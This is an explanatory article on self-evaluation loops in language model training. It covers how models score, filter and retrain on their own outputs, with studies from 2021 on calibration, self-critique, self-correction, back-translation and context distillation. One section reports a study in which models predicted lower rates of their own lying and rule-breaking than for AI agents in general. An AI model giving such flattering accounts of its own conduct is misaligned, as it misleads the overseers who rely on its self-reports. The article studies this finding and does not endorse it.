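# Self-evaluation loops in language model training: when they improve a model and when they amplify its errors, from the experiments of 2021 onward

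## What a self-evaluation loop is

A self-evaluation loop is a training procedure in which a language model's judgements of its own outputs determine what it learns from next. Most methods for improving a language model after its initial training need some way to tell good outputs from bad ones. For a long time that meant paying people to read them, but the model itself is the obvious substitute. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, give two reasons to seek an alternative to human raters: human supervision is expensive to scale, and as models approach human ability in a domain, human ratings may carry too little information to improve them further.

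In a simple self-evaluation loop, a developer gives a model an arithmetic question and has it write eight answers. The developer then prompts the same model to rate each answer from 1 to 10. Suppose four of them get an 8 or better. The developer trains the model briefly, a step called fine-tuning, to make it more likely to write answers like those four. The process then repeats with the updated model and new questions. A real run uses thousands of questions per round.

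Suppose four of the eight answers are correct according to an answer key the model never sees. If three of the four top-rated answers are correct, then 75% of the training material is correct, compared with 50% of the model's raw output. But the model may have a habitual mistake that reads well, and may give equally high ratings to answers that contain it. If only one of the four top-rated answers is correct, then only 25% of the training material is correct and the update reinforces the mistake.

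The answer key is an outside measure, a measure of quality that the model does not produce. Other outside measures include human ratings and unit tests, which are small programs that check whether code does what it should. The loop is a virtuous cycle when quality by an outside measure rises from round to round, and a vicious cycle when errors grow or become entrenched, whatever the model's own ratings show.

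### The four steps

Every such loop has four steps: generate, score, select and update. The model first acts as the generator, producing candidate answers to prompts. The scorer, which may be the same model, then rates each candidate; a rating that a model gives its own output is called a self-score. Selection turns the rated candidates into training material, and the update uses that material to change the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The updated model generates the next round's answers and often scores them too, so a bad judgement in one round can affect both the writing and the judging in the next.

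Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, put the cycle into mathematical form. Write fₜ(y | x) for the probability that the model in round t gives answer y to prompt x. Each answer has a true quality u(x, y), which the loop does not observe, and a score û(x, y), which stands in for it. A weight function w converts scores into weights of zero or more. Selection then defines a target distribution,

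target(y | x) ∝ fₜ(y | x) · w(û(x, y)),

and the update looks for a new model fₜ₊₁ that imitates the target as closely as possible. In the eight-answer example, w equals 1 for scores of 8 and above and 0 for the rest.

In the formula, the weight multiplies a probability that the model already assigns, so the target contains only answers that the generator could already have written. The true quality u does not appear in the formula, so only the score guides the loop.

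### How training changes a model

A language model writes by sampling from the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). It assigns each one a probability, draws one, appends it and repeats. Because the draws are random, the same prompt yields different answers on different runs. A setting called temperature controls how often the less likely tokens come up. If the model always took the most likely token, all eight answers would be identical and there would be nothing to choose between. Song and colleagues drew 128 answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.7.

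*Supervised fine-tuning* adjusts a model's weights to raise the probability of a target answer to a prompt. Human writers usually supply the targets, but in a loop that filters, the targets are the model's own answers that scored above a threshold. Training maximises the average of log f(y | x) over these answers, where f(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to answer y given prompt x. The model learns nothing directly from the rejected answers.

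*Reinforcement learning* trains a model on numerical scores instead of target text. The model writes an answer, a reward function scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

The reward often comes from a *preference model*, which developers train on comparisons to give the better of two outputs a higher score. In the standard version, the predicted probability that answer A beats answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the preference model's score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 for A gives 88%. Preference models are best known for their use in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon and colleagues, 2024) describes it, annotators compare outputs, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and reinforcement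 learning then optimises the language model against those predictions.

Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the new model close to the old one, and they measure the distance by *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler). For two distributions P and Q it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log(P(y)/Q(y)).

It is zero when the two agree everywhere and grows as P puts weight on outcomes that Q considers unlikely. Take a coin that lands heads 90% of the time as P and a fair coin as Q: the divergence is about 0.37 in natural-log units. Swapping the two gives about 0.51, so the order matters. With the penalty included, the loop maximises the average of

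û(x, y) − β log(f(y | x)/fₜ(y | x)),

where the average runs over the new model's answers. The second term is then β times the KL divergence from the old model. The solution is the target distribution above with w(s) = exp(s/β). Take two answers that were equally likely, one scored 8 and the other 6. With β = 1 the first ends up with 88% of the probability that the two share; with β = 10 it gets only 55%. A small β therefore trusts the scorer a great deal.

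*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, rearranges the same solution to give the reward. If the best model f for a reward r is proportional to fₜ · exp(r/β), then r equals β log(f/fₜ) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. This constant cancels in a comparison of two answers to the same prompt. Developers can therefore replace r with β log(f/fₜ) in the preference formula and fit the language model to the comparisons without training a separate preference model.

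### How loops differ

Loops differ first in which model scores the outputs. If the current model scores them, the standard changes with every update. Using a frozen copy of an earlier version keeps the standard fixed, including any faults that version had. A separate scorer may have different faults, but if it learned from the first model's judgements, it probably shares some of that model's faults.

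The literature's usual term, self-improvement, doesn't specify whether the model judges its own outputs. Yang and colleagues use it for any iterative procedure that runs without continuous human supervision, and their definition explicitly allows outside teacher models, verifiers and reward models. Under that definition, a paper could report successful self-improvement from a loop in which a compiler did all the checking and the model judged nothing.

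The form of the judgement also varies. Song and colleagues tested three methods. The first asks the model to label an answer "Correct" or "Incorrect" and uses the probability of "Correct" as the score. The second has the model reason in writing before it gives a verdict or a score from 1 to 10. The third is a knockout tournament in which the model compares answers in pairs and picks the winner of each.

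Developers then put the judgement to one of four uses.

| Use of the judgement | What reaches the update | Usual training method |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | Answers above a threshold, or a top share of them | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Ranking | Pairs of a better and a worse answer | DPO, or a preference model and then reinforcement learning |
| Prompt for a rewrite | The revised answer | Supervised fine-tuning |
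| Reward | Every sampled answer with its score | Reinforcement learning |

These uses keep different amounts of the information in a judgement. Pan and colleagues note that training only on well-rated outputs may limit a model's ability to recognise and correct bad ones, which is an argument for training on pairs of better and worse outputs. A rewrite needs a critique in words, because a score of 4 out of 10 does not show what to fix. Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, used both ranking and rewriting guided by written principles. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) arranges training methods by how much they compress a judgement, from the full text of a critique to a single number.

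The remaining choice is whether and where to use an outside measure. Researchers nearly always use one to report results, but it affects the loop only when it helps decide what the model trains on. Tayal and colleagues list filters that use an outside measure and filters that don't. Some loops keep a chain of reasoning only if its final answer matches an answer key. Others keep the answer that most samples agree on, or ask the model to judge. Agreement among samples isn't independent confirmation, because they all come from one model, and a mistake that the model makes most of the time will be kept.

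### Revising an answer and changing the model

A model can also criticise and improve an answer within a single conversation, without any change to its weights. Pan and colleagues call this post-hoc correction. It is useful in practice because it works even on commercial models whose weights outsiders cannot access.

Tayal and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coding agent, a model that works on software with tools. Within one task, the agent writes a patch, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. If developers later fine-tune the model on its successful and failed attempts, the same feedback changes how it handles future tasks. *Self-Improvement in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of models that handle images as well as text, uses the term self-improvement only for the second case, in which a model trains on a dataset it curated itself. The improved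 model can then be the starting point for another round. Answers refined within a task can become part of the training dataset.

A bad training update stays in the model and can affect its later answers, whereas a bad revision spoils only one. To revise well, the model must find a fault and repair it, but to filter answers for training it only has to rank better ones above worse ones more often than chance. A model that is poor at repairing its answers may still be useful for choosing among eight of them, so experiments on revision do not establish what happens when the same judgements are used for training.

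### Self-training before language models

The idea is much older than language models. Scudder (1965), in *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines*, analysed a machine that learns to detect an unknown, fixed pattern. The machine converges to the optimal detector when a teacher supplies the right answers. Scudder then replaced the teacher with the machine's own output. This version never reaches the optimum, but he showed that it performs almost as well in any practical case. *Learning without a teacher*, a 1966 review, sorted the existing schemes into six classes and found all of them feasible, but found few useful methods for telling which was best.

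The modern form, self-training, works on classifiers, programs that sort inputs into fixed categories. *Self-Training* (Amini, Feofanov and colleagues, 2022) sets out the algorithm. A classifier first learns from a small set of examples that people have labelled. It then predicts labels for unlabelled examples, and the algorithm adds the most confident predictions to the training set as if they were correct. These predicted labels are called pseudo-labels, and *The Role of Pseudo-labels in Self-training Linear Classifiers* (2022) describes them as "only pseudo-correct". A new classifier trains on the labelled and pseudo-labelled examples, and the process repeats. Yarowsky used the method in 1995 to decide whether "plant" in a given sentence meant a factory or a living thing.

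This method also depends on selecting which predictions to train on. Amini and colleagues explain that if every prediction were added to the training set at once, the new classifier would perform exactly like the old one. A confidence threshold prevents this, but no setting is safe. A low threshold lets in wrong labels, and a very high one relies too heavily on the classifier's confidence, which can be biased because it is based on so few labelled examples.

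Well before language models, researchers knew that such a procedure can teach a model its own errors. Zhu (2007), in *Semi-Supervised Learning Literature Survey*, wrote that "a classification mistake can reinforce itself" and mentioned one remedy, dropping a pseudo-label when confidence in it later falls. He also warned that unlabelled data can lower accuracy when a method's assumptions do not fit the problem. Several researchers had seen this happen, but little had been published about it, and Zhu suspected publication bias. Amini and colleagues cite later work on image classification that describes "snowball effects" from accumulating pseudo-labelling mistakes.

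Co-training, which Blum and Mitchell proposed in 1998, was an early attempt to add a second classifier as a judge. The two classifiers use different features of the same examples, and each supplies labels for the other. As Zhu explains, the method assumes that either set of features is enough to train a good classifier, and that the two sets are statistically independent within each category. The second condition is harder to meet. It means that the examples that are easy for one classifier are scattered at random with respect to the other's features, so the other classifier learns something new from them.

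Self-training used a classifier's confidence in one of a few fixed labels as its score. Nobody could ask such a program whether an explanation was clear or a proof complete. Tayal and colleagues say this changed with large language models, citing the GPT-3 paper of 2020. People could now give models corrections, preferences and constraints in ordinary language, and the models could increasingly act on them. That makes 2021 the first full year in which a researcher could ask a model in words whether a piece of text was good. Tayal and colleagues report that the number of papers on self-correction and related kinds of language feedback has grown from a handful in early 2020 to several hundred.

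Language models also took over more of the process. In self-training, the inputs are real data, the model adds only the labels, and the human-labelled examples stay in the training set every round. A language model can instead write the whole training example and grade it, and a developer can run such a loop without any human-checked data.

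## How well a model can judge its own output

A loop can improve a model only if its scorer tends to rate better outputs higher, and researchers can test that before training anything on the scores. Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, tested whether language models recognise threats, insults and similar faults in generated text, an ability they call self-diagnosis. Their prompt puts the text in quotation marks and adds a question, such as "Does the above text contain a threat?", followed by the word "Answer:". The model doesn't need to write anything. The score comes from the probabilities it assigns to "Yes" and "No" as the next word:

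score = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No)).

If "Yes" gets 30%, "No" gets 10% and other words share the rest, the score is 0.75.

The researchers tested the models on sentences written by GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, and checked their judgments against Perspective API, an automatic service that rates text for toxicity. For each of six faults, they used the 10,000 sentences Perspective rated most likely to show it and the 10,000 it rated least likely. The smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters (adjustable weights), did no better than chance on any of the six. The largest, with 1.5 billion, averaged 72.7% accuracy. T5, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, reached 87.3%, but it was judging GPT-2's text, not its own.

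These figures probably overstate the models' ability, because the test used only the clearest cases, while a loop often involves choosing between similar answers. Perspective is also an imperfect measure. On a small sample, its toxicity scores correlated at 0.65 with human ratings (1 is a perfect linear match, 0 is none), about the same as with the largest GPT-2's scores. Removing the words "Question:" and "Answer:" from the prompt also made almost every model much worse.

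### Using the judgement while writing

Such a score can be used to discard bad texts after the model has written them, but Schick and colleagues point out that this is inefficient and fails if a model constantly produces biased text. Their alternative, self-debiasing, influences each word choice as the model writes, without changing its weights.

At each step the model predicts the next word w twice, once from the ordinary input x and once from the same input with a sentence such as "The following text contains a threat:" in front. The added sentence makes threatening words more likely, so the difference

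Δ(w) = p(w | x) − p(w | x with the added sentence)

is negative for them. The method multiplies the ordinary probability of each word by 1 if Δ is zero or positive and by e^(λΔ) if it is negative, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose a word has a 10% probability ordinarily and 15% after the added sentence. With λ = 10 the multiplier is 0.61, and with λ = 50 it is 0.08. Asking directly for text without threats would be simpler, but language models of that period often misunderstood negation.

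The largest GPT-2 continued 1,225 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, and Perspective checked the continuations for six faults. On average, it flagged each fault in 39.4% of them. Self-debiasing cut this average to 28.8% with λ = 10 and 17.6% with λ = 100, though the stronger setting made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Human raters read continuations of 100 of the prompts, and the average rate they found fell from 25.2% to 12.7% with self-debiasing. Perspective's average rate for the same texts was much higher but also fell, from 43.8% to 19.7%.

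A second test counted how often a model preferred the more stereotyped of two nearly identical sentences, with 50% meaning no preference. Self-debiasing lowered the overall figure for all three models tested, but raised it for stereotypes about sexual orientation, from 67.9% to 77.4% in one model. The researchers suggest that both sentences in some of these pairs are offensive, which would give the method no basis for telling them apart.

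### Training a model to score

Developers can also train a scorer for the purpose. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, compared two ways of doing so, using Anthropic models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters. (The same paper introduced context distillation, which trains the effect of a prompt into a model's weights.) Both methods start from pairs of a better and a worse text. Imitation learning fine-tunes a model on the better texts alone and then ranks new texts by the average log probability the model gives their tokens. A preference model learns from both members of the pair by minimising

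log(1 + e^(r_bad − r_good)),

where r is its score. This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the preference formula gives to the right choice. It is 0.69 when the two scores are equal and 0.13 when the better text leads by 2.

Preference models did much better than models trained by imitation on tasks where quality is a matter of degree, such as ranking summaries or choosing the most sensible continuation of an event, and their advantage often grew with model size. On pass/fail tasks, such as whether code passes its tests or whether an action is morally acceptable, the two performed about equally. Askell and colleagues find this fairly intuitive, because when quality is graded, a model trained by imitation must either learn only from the very best examples, which leaves little data, or also copy many mediocre ones.

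Anthropic's code experiment resembles the scoring and selection steps of a loop. Models wrote solutions to Python functions, and unit tests sorted these into correct and incorrect ones for training the scorers. At test time, each scorer ranked 100 new solutions per function. The scorer trained on preferences did little better than the one trained by imitation, possibly because the code models had already seen a lot of Python. A separate experiment on mathematics, with only thousands of training problems, found a clearer advantage for a trained verifier. With some of Anthropic's preference models, the chance that the top-ranked solution was correct did not always rise as the number of candidates grew. A larger set of candidates is more likely to include a wrong answer that the scorer overrates.

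Human comparisons are expensive, so the researchers also tried training preference models first on millions of pairs from Stack Exchange, Reddit and reverted vandalism on Wikipedia. This helped the larger models learn new tasks from a few hundred or a few thousand comparisons. Converting the rankings into simple labels of good and bad before this training worked better, raising accuracy by about 5 percentage points with 500 comparisons from the new task. The researchers suggest that a detailed ranking learned in one domain may conflict with the ranking in the next, so the model has to unlearn it. They tested this with arbitrary rankings of letter pairs. When the first ranking differed enough from the second, training on the first gave worse results than skipping it.

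### Telling human text from model text

A scorer can also learn without ratings, by training to distinguish human writing from a model's. Askell and colleagues trained such a discriminator to predict whether a human had written each token in a text. Its training data mixed human text, text from a 13-billion-parameter model, and human passages that the model had continued. They then had a language model produce 100 answers to each item in a few language benchmarks and ranked the answers by how human the discriminator scored them. The language model's own probabilities gave a better ranking.

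The reason lies in what a discriminator measures. Write P(t) for the probability that a human writes token t in a given context, and f(t) for the probability that the model does. If half the tokens come from each, an ideal discriminator gives the probability of a human source as

D(t) = P(t) / (P(t) + f(t)).

The discriminator's score for a token depends only on the ratio between the probabilities that humans and the model give it, so the score doesn't show how likely the token is. Suppose humans write a common word 40% of the time and the model writes it 50% of the time, while humans write a rare word 2% of the time and the model writes it 1% of the time. The discriminator gives the common word 0.44 and the rare word 0.67, even though humans use the rare word one-twentieth as often.

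Formula D.2 in the paper corrects this by combining the discriminator with the language model:

P_ensemble(t) = [D(t) / (1 − D(t))] · f(t).

For an ideal discriminator, D/(1 − D) equals P/f, so multiplying it by f, the model's distribution, gives P, the human distribution. In the example, the common word gets 0.8 × 50% = 40% and the rare word gets 2 × 1% = 2%, which are the human frequencies. A trained discriminator only approximates the ideal one, and its output makes a poor ranking by itself, but combining it with the language model's probabilities did improve on the model's own ranking. The product has the same form as the target distribution of a loop.

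Askell and colleagues studied scorers partly because they expected that a model which finds it very hard to learn to recognise good outcomes would also have trouble learning to produce them. They considered this argument strongest when a preference model supplies the reward for reinforcement learning, because training then pushes the generator towards whatever the preference model rates highly. The argument applies only to improvement through scores, since a model that learned by imitating good examples can write well without being a good judge.

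### Finding a fault and explaining it

A model may be able to detect a bad answer without being able to describe what is wrong with it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI measured this gap in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They used human examples to fine-tune models to summarise one aspect of a passage, judge whether a summary had a flaw, describe the flaw and rewrite the summary. Because one model learned all the tasks together, it had the same knowledge when criticising a summary as when writing one.

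To compare the abilities on one scale, the researchers measured each by the quality of the answers it yields. Generation (G) is the average quality of a single answer. For discrimination (D), the model writes two answers and keeps the one it judges less likely to be flawed, based on its yes/no score. For critique (C), the model writes two answers and a critique of each, people judge whether each critique is valid and how severe the flaw is, and the answer with the less severe flaw is kept. The GD gap is D minus G, the GC gap is C minus G, and the CD gap is D minus C.

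Selecting answers by the model's own discrimination (D) or critiques (C) gave better results than generation alone (G), except on tasks that a model could not do at all. The models could therefore improve their results by choosing between their own answers, an advantage that later work formalises as the generation-verification gap. The CD gap, which is the advantage of discrimination over critique, was positive for summaries and a logic puzzle but negative for addition and reading comprehension. For summaries, it stayed roughly constant as models grew.

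A positive CD gap suggests that a model has information about flaws that its critiques don't describe. For summaries, Saunders and colleagues note that the discriminator may instead have learned to recognise the style of human writers whose answers tended to be worse. Critique selected worse summaries than the discriminator did, even though a person discarded the invalid critiques and the discriminator had no such help. For a task like this, a loop that filters answers would draw on a stronger ability than one that needs the model to explain what is wrong.

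Larger models were better at finding faults in their own summaries, even though those faults were subtler. Human labellers found nothing to criticise in more than 30% of the strongest models' summaries, compared with fewer than 15% of the weakest models'. The ability to write helpful critiques improved even faster with size than the summaries did. Larger models could use critiques to improve their summaries, but small models gained little or nothing. With the same computing power, large models did about as well by writing eight fresh answers and keeping the one they scored highest as by revising from a carefully selected critique. Writing eight direct revisions and choosing among them may have worked better than either.

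Scores for the summaries were checked against the judgement of human labellers, who missed some flaws. Labellers who saw critiques written by a model found about 50% more flaws than labellers who worked alone. When two labellers compared the same answers, they agreed only about 75% of the time. A scorer could therefore find a real flaw and still be marked wrong by the labellers.

### How confident a model is in its answer

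Questions with known answers give a firmer test. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters on trivia, arithmetic, word problems, programming and passage completion. They then showed the model its proposed answer and asked whether it was true or false. The self-score is the probability the model assigns to "True", which they call P(True).

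A model's scores for its own answers are calibrated if they match how often the answers are correct, so that answers scored 0.7 are correct about 70% of the time. The scores discriminate if correct answers tend to score higher than incorrect ones. Researchers often measure discrimination with AUROC, the chance that a random correct answer outscores a random incorrect one, which is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect separation. A model that scores every correct answer 0.52 and every incorrect one 0.51 discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated. Its scores could be used to pick a correct answer from a set of eight, if there is one, but a filter that keeps only answers scoring above 0.6 would reject them all.

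With no worked examples in the prompt, P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being correct, was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Twenty examples made it reasonably calibrated but did less to separate right answers from wrong ones. Showing the model five of its own answers to the question before asking about one of them helped considerably on short-answer tasks, and less on code and word problems. Larger models judged better in nearly every case. Among answers with P(True) above 0.5, accuracy was well above the model's usual accuracy, and the difference grew with model size. Kadavath and colleagues conclude that models' ability to verify answers was improving faster than their ability to generate them.

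That difference in accuracy may overstate how useful the scorer is in a loop. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy questions right and 10% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each, and the scorer recognises only which questions are hard. Keeping answers that score above 0.5 raises accuracy from 50% to 90%, but the scorer still cannot tell a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question. A loop that relied on it would train mostly on questions the model already answers well. This is why Saunders and colleagues compared answers to the same question. P(True) probably reflects both how hard the question is and whether the particular answer is right, and the accuracy figures don't separate the two.

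Answers from smaller models were easier for models of every size to classify as right or wrong, and a model had more difficulty judging its own answers than those of smaller models. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers may lie close to the boundary of what it considers valid, or that it may be overconfident about them. A model usually has no explicit way to know that it wrote the answer it is judging. This difficulty is different from self-preference, a scorer's tendency to rate its own outputs above equally good ones from elsewhere, but both make it risky to assume that a model that judges other text well will judge its own equally well.

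The researchers also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. They labelled each question by sampling 30 answers and counting the correct ones. A model trained on trivia predicted its success on other trivia well, with an AUROC of 0.86, but this fell to 0.61 on passage completion. Adding passage completion and other tasks to the training raised the passage completion score to 0.85. To test whether the predictions reflected only the general difficulty of a question, the researchers compared two models of equal size trained on different data. Each model's predictions were slightly specific to its own abilities. On trivia questions that only model A answered correctly, A's average confidence was 46% and B's was 41%. On those that only B answered correctly, B's was 48% and A's was 41%.

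Later training can damage calibration. In the same study, models trained with RLHF looked badly miscalibrated, because RLHF concentrates probability on behaviour that earns a high reward. Raising the temperature of their predictions to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three evaluations. A higher temperature makes probabilities less extreme without changing which of two options the model rates as more likely, so RLHF had mainly made the probabilities too extreme. More intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that adjusting the temperature can't repair.

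### Revising without outside feedback

A model that can judge its answers somewhat better than chance may still fail to fix its mistakes. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether models could revise their first answers to reasoning problems without outside feedback, which they call intrinsic self-correction. The models struggled to correct themselves, and sometimes their revised answers were worse overall than the originals.

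A model that can spot some of its errors may still lose accuracy when it revises its answers, because it can also make correct answers wrong. Suppose it gets 80 of 100 problems right. If revision spoils one in ten of its correct answers, it loses 8, so it must fix 8 of the 20 wrong ones, or 40%, to keep the same accuracy. This gets harder as the first answers improve. At 95 right out of 100, the same rate would spoil more correct answers than there are wrong ones to fix.

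A model's own faulty reasoning can also mislead it. Kadavath and colleagues gave a trained confidence predictor hints taken from the 52-billion-parameter model's failed attempts at word problems. The predictor gave lower confidence than it did with correct hints, but the wrong reasoning still partly misled it. A model that rereads its first attempt before revising is similarly exposed to its own errors.

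This result does not necessarily conflict with the OpenAI study, in which revision improved summaries, because the conditions differed. OpenAI had trained its models on human-written critiques and revisions, and the procedure kept the original summary when the model scored it higher than the revision. A summary can also improve gradually by gaining a missing detail, whereas revising a solution to a reasoning problem often replaces one final answer with another.

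In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1-Zero, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose final answers a program could check. During this training the model began to re-examine its steps and try other approaches before giving an answer. Developers have since used similar training widely, so the 2023 result is no longer a good guide to whether current models can correct a mistake while they reason. It doesn't overturn the finding about unaided revision, however, because R1-Zero learned which revisions helped from an outside check, even though it no longer needs that check when it answers a question.

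### Judging its own behaviour

Some self-judgements are about a model's general conduct rather than a particular answer. A developer might ask a model how often it would give in to a user who wrongly disputes a correct answer, or whether it would lie under pressure. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) compared models' answers to such questions with their measured behaviour, using twelve model configurations from six companies. Their nine evaluations included tests of demographic bias, lying, and breaking rules while using tools. For each evaluation, they asked a model to predict how often it would behave in a certain way under different conditions, then correlated the predictions with the measured rates.

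A match between a model's description and its behaviour might only reflect general information about how AI systems usually behave. To test for this, the researchers asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general" and checked whether other models' predictions were just as accurate.

| Information supplied | Model's prediction about itself | Its prediction about AI agents in general | Prediction from other models |
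|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The model's measured record in other conditions | 0.19 | not reported | 0.28 |
| The exact test items | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

The figures are average correlations. In the first and third rows, the last column uses what other models predicted about themselves. In the second row, it uses predictions by a separate model, Claude Sonnet 4, which read the same record. More information helped, but asking the model about itself never gave the best result. Averaging the measured behaviour of the other models, without asking any model for a prediction, gave 0.53.

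These results would mean little if all models behaved alike, because a model would then have no individual traits to predict. On a test of which subjects are hard for a model, only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to each model. On some tests of rule-following with tools, the share was as much as 97%, and self-predictions were weak there too. Some of that weakness may come from the difficulty of forecasting, because those tests involve long interactions and the model saw only the start of each one. The newest models in the study, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were better than earlier ones at predicting how AI assistants behave in general, but not detectably better at predicting how their own behavior differed.

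The one consistent effect of asking models about themselves was that they predicted lower rates of harmful behaviour than they did for AI agents in general, by 15 percentage points on average. Asking a model which of two situations would produce more of a behaviour worked better than asking for a rate, with a correlation of 0.22 against 0.04. Blandfort and Pawar attribute part of this improvement to the model not having to state an incriminating number about itself. Comparisons may help a self-evaluation loop for the same reason, but the study did not test scorers that rate finished answers, which is an easier task than forecasting one's own conduct.

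*A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, 2026) cites studies in which models predicted their own behaviour better than other models could, and one that found no such advantage when models answered questions about their understanding of language. Accurate self-prediction also doesn't prove that a model uses any internal information, because the model may infer the answer from the same text an outsider would see.

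Training can improve a model's self-descriptions, but it can also leave them partly out of date. When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models on records of the models' own behaviour, the models could learn to predict that behaviour, but the gains did not carry over broadly to other behaviours. The training also changed the recorded behaviour, so the new descriptions partly fitted the models as they had been before. A self-evaluation loop risks the same mismatch whenever its scorer learns from the outputs of an earlier version, because each update changes the kinds of mistakes the scorer has to recognise.

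Geiping trained models to report facts about their own computation, such as how certain they were about the next word, or which of their many specialised subnetworks had processed a given word most strongly. He generated the training questions and their correct answers from the current model as it changed. One of the models has 256 such subnetworks in each layer, so a guess would be right less than 1% of the time. Models learned to report several kinds of internal fact without losing other abilities. This training is possible because anyone with full access to the model can check the reports exactly against its internal computation. That computation contains no comparable record of whether an essay is good or a proof is correct.

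## The first loops: retraining a model on selected outputs of its own

In 2021 and 2022, some researchers tested whether language models could judge text, while others were already training models on text that models had written. These training procedures differed mainly in how they selected the outputs to train on, and some early ones used no score.

### Training without a score

Translation systems normally learn from pairs of sentences with the same meaning in two languages. Such pairs are scarce for most languages, so researchers looked for ways to use separate texts in each language. The usual method is back-translation. The system translates a real French sentence into English, then trains to turn that English back into the original French. The English may be clumsy, but a person wrote the French that the system learns to produce. *Phrase-Based & Neural Unsupervised Machine Translation*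 (Lample, Ott and colleagues, 2018) used this method with a careful starting point and reached a BLEU score of 28.1 on a standard English-French test. BLEU runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human one.

In *Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation with Generative Language Models Only*, Han, Babuschkin and colleagues (2021) used language models for the whole procedure. They used GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, to translate 1,024 sentences in each direction. They put these translations, three at a time, into the prompts of a smaller model as examples to follow, and the smaller model translated four million sentences each way. The researchers then removed the examples and fine-tuned the smaller model on its own translations, so that it learned to translate without examples. This is a form of distillation, which means training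 a model to reproduce the outputs of another model, or its own outputs from better conditions. They then did a first pass of back-translation on the same data, followed by 40 rounds with about a million new translations in each direction per round.

Nothing in this procedure rated the translations. The only filter removed pairs in which one sentence was more than twice as long as the other. BLEU still rose a long way:

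| Stage | 125M parameters, into French | 125M, into English | 1.3B parameters, into French | 1.3B, into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three examples in the prompt | 1.0 | 4.5 | 13.6 | 22.1 |
| After distillation | 0.6 | 4.3 | 22.2 | 31.1 |
| After first back-translation | 7.9 | 1.5 | 34.7 | 30.5 |
| After 40 more rounds | 30.5 | 27.2 | 39.1 | 35.4 |

Distillation, which trained the model to reproduce its own unfiltered translations, helped the larger model by about 9 points but did nothing for the smallest, whose translations were nearly worthless. Back-translation eventually improved even the smallest model, though its scores first rose and fell from round to round. Each direction of translation supplies the training inputs for the other, so a very weak direction limits the other. Han and colleagues compare the method to reinforcement learning, with the symmetry of translation taking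 the place of a reward. They also think the models had already learned much of the necessary French from their original training on web text, and that back-translation brought it out.

The starting examples mattered surprisingly little. Using human translations in the prompts instead of GPT-3's made almost no difference to the final scores, and a 760-million-parameter model that started from three human translations still scored 38.0 on translation into French. The sampling temperature in the first back-translation mattered more. Raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered the score into French by about 7 points.

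More rounds did not always help either. When the 1.3-billion-parameter model started from millions of GPT-3's translations instead of its own, the 40 rounds raised its score for translating into French from 39.1 to 39.8 but lowered its score for translating into English from 36.5 to 36.0. The researchers suspected that it was overfitting to the benchmark's training text, so they drew half of the sentences from a different collection of human-written web text. That raised the score for translating into French to 42.1, a record for unsupervised translation at the time.

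A score can still help a back-translation loop. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Language Model-Driven Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation*, pointed to the noise and errors in plain back-translation. They used a language model to weight the synthetic data in each round, and beat the best earlier systems by more than 3 BLEU points. Back-translation can work without a score because the target sentence is real. Few tasks can be reversed to get a real target in this way. An essay, for example, can't be turned back into the one question that prompted it.

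Context distillation, the technique from Askell and colleagues that trains the effect of a prompt into a model's weights, also needs no score. Their prompt contained 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, with an assistant that was always polite, helpful and accurate. A prompt of that length uses up space and computing power in every conversation. To avoid this, they trained a new model to behave without the prompt as the original behaved with it, by minimising

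L = KL(p₀(X | C) ‖ p(X)).

Here p₀ is the original model, C the prompt, p the new model and X text from a large corpus. At each point in the text, the original model computes probabilities for the next token from the prompt and the preceding text, and the new model learns to give the same probabilities without the prompt. Suppose only two next tokens are possible, and the original model gives the polite one 80% with the prompt and 50% without it. The loss starts at about 0.19 and falls to zero when the new model gives the polite token 80% without the prompt.

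Fine-tuning on the conversations themselves would have a different effect, which the researchers illustrate with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with that list in its prompt predicts 64 next. A model fine-tuned on the list assigns a higher probability to lists of that kind, so it doesn't begin with 64, although it follows the pattern once the counting starts.

Distillation lowered the toxicity of the larger models' text about as much as the prompt did, as measured by an automatic detector. People who talked to both versions preferred the prompted one about 53% of the time, which is weak evidence that distillation made the model slightly worse. Training used the original model's predictions as targets without separating good ones from bad, so any fault that remains under the prompt passes into the new weights. Askell and colleagues observed that their models invented facts in conversation.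 They ran the procedure once and left repeated use to future work.

### A critic trained on human labels

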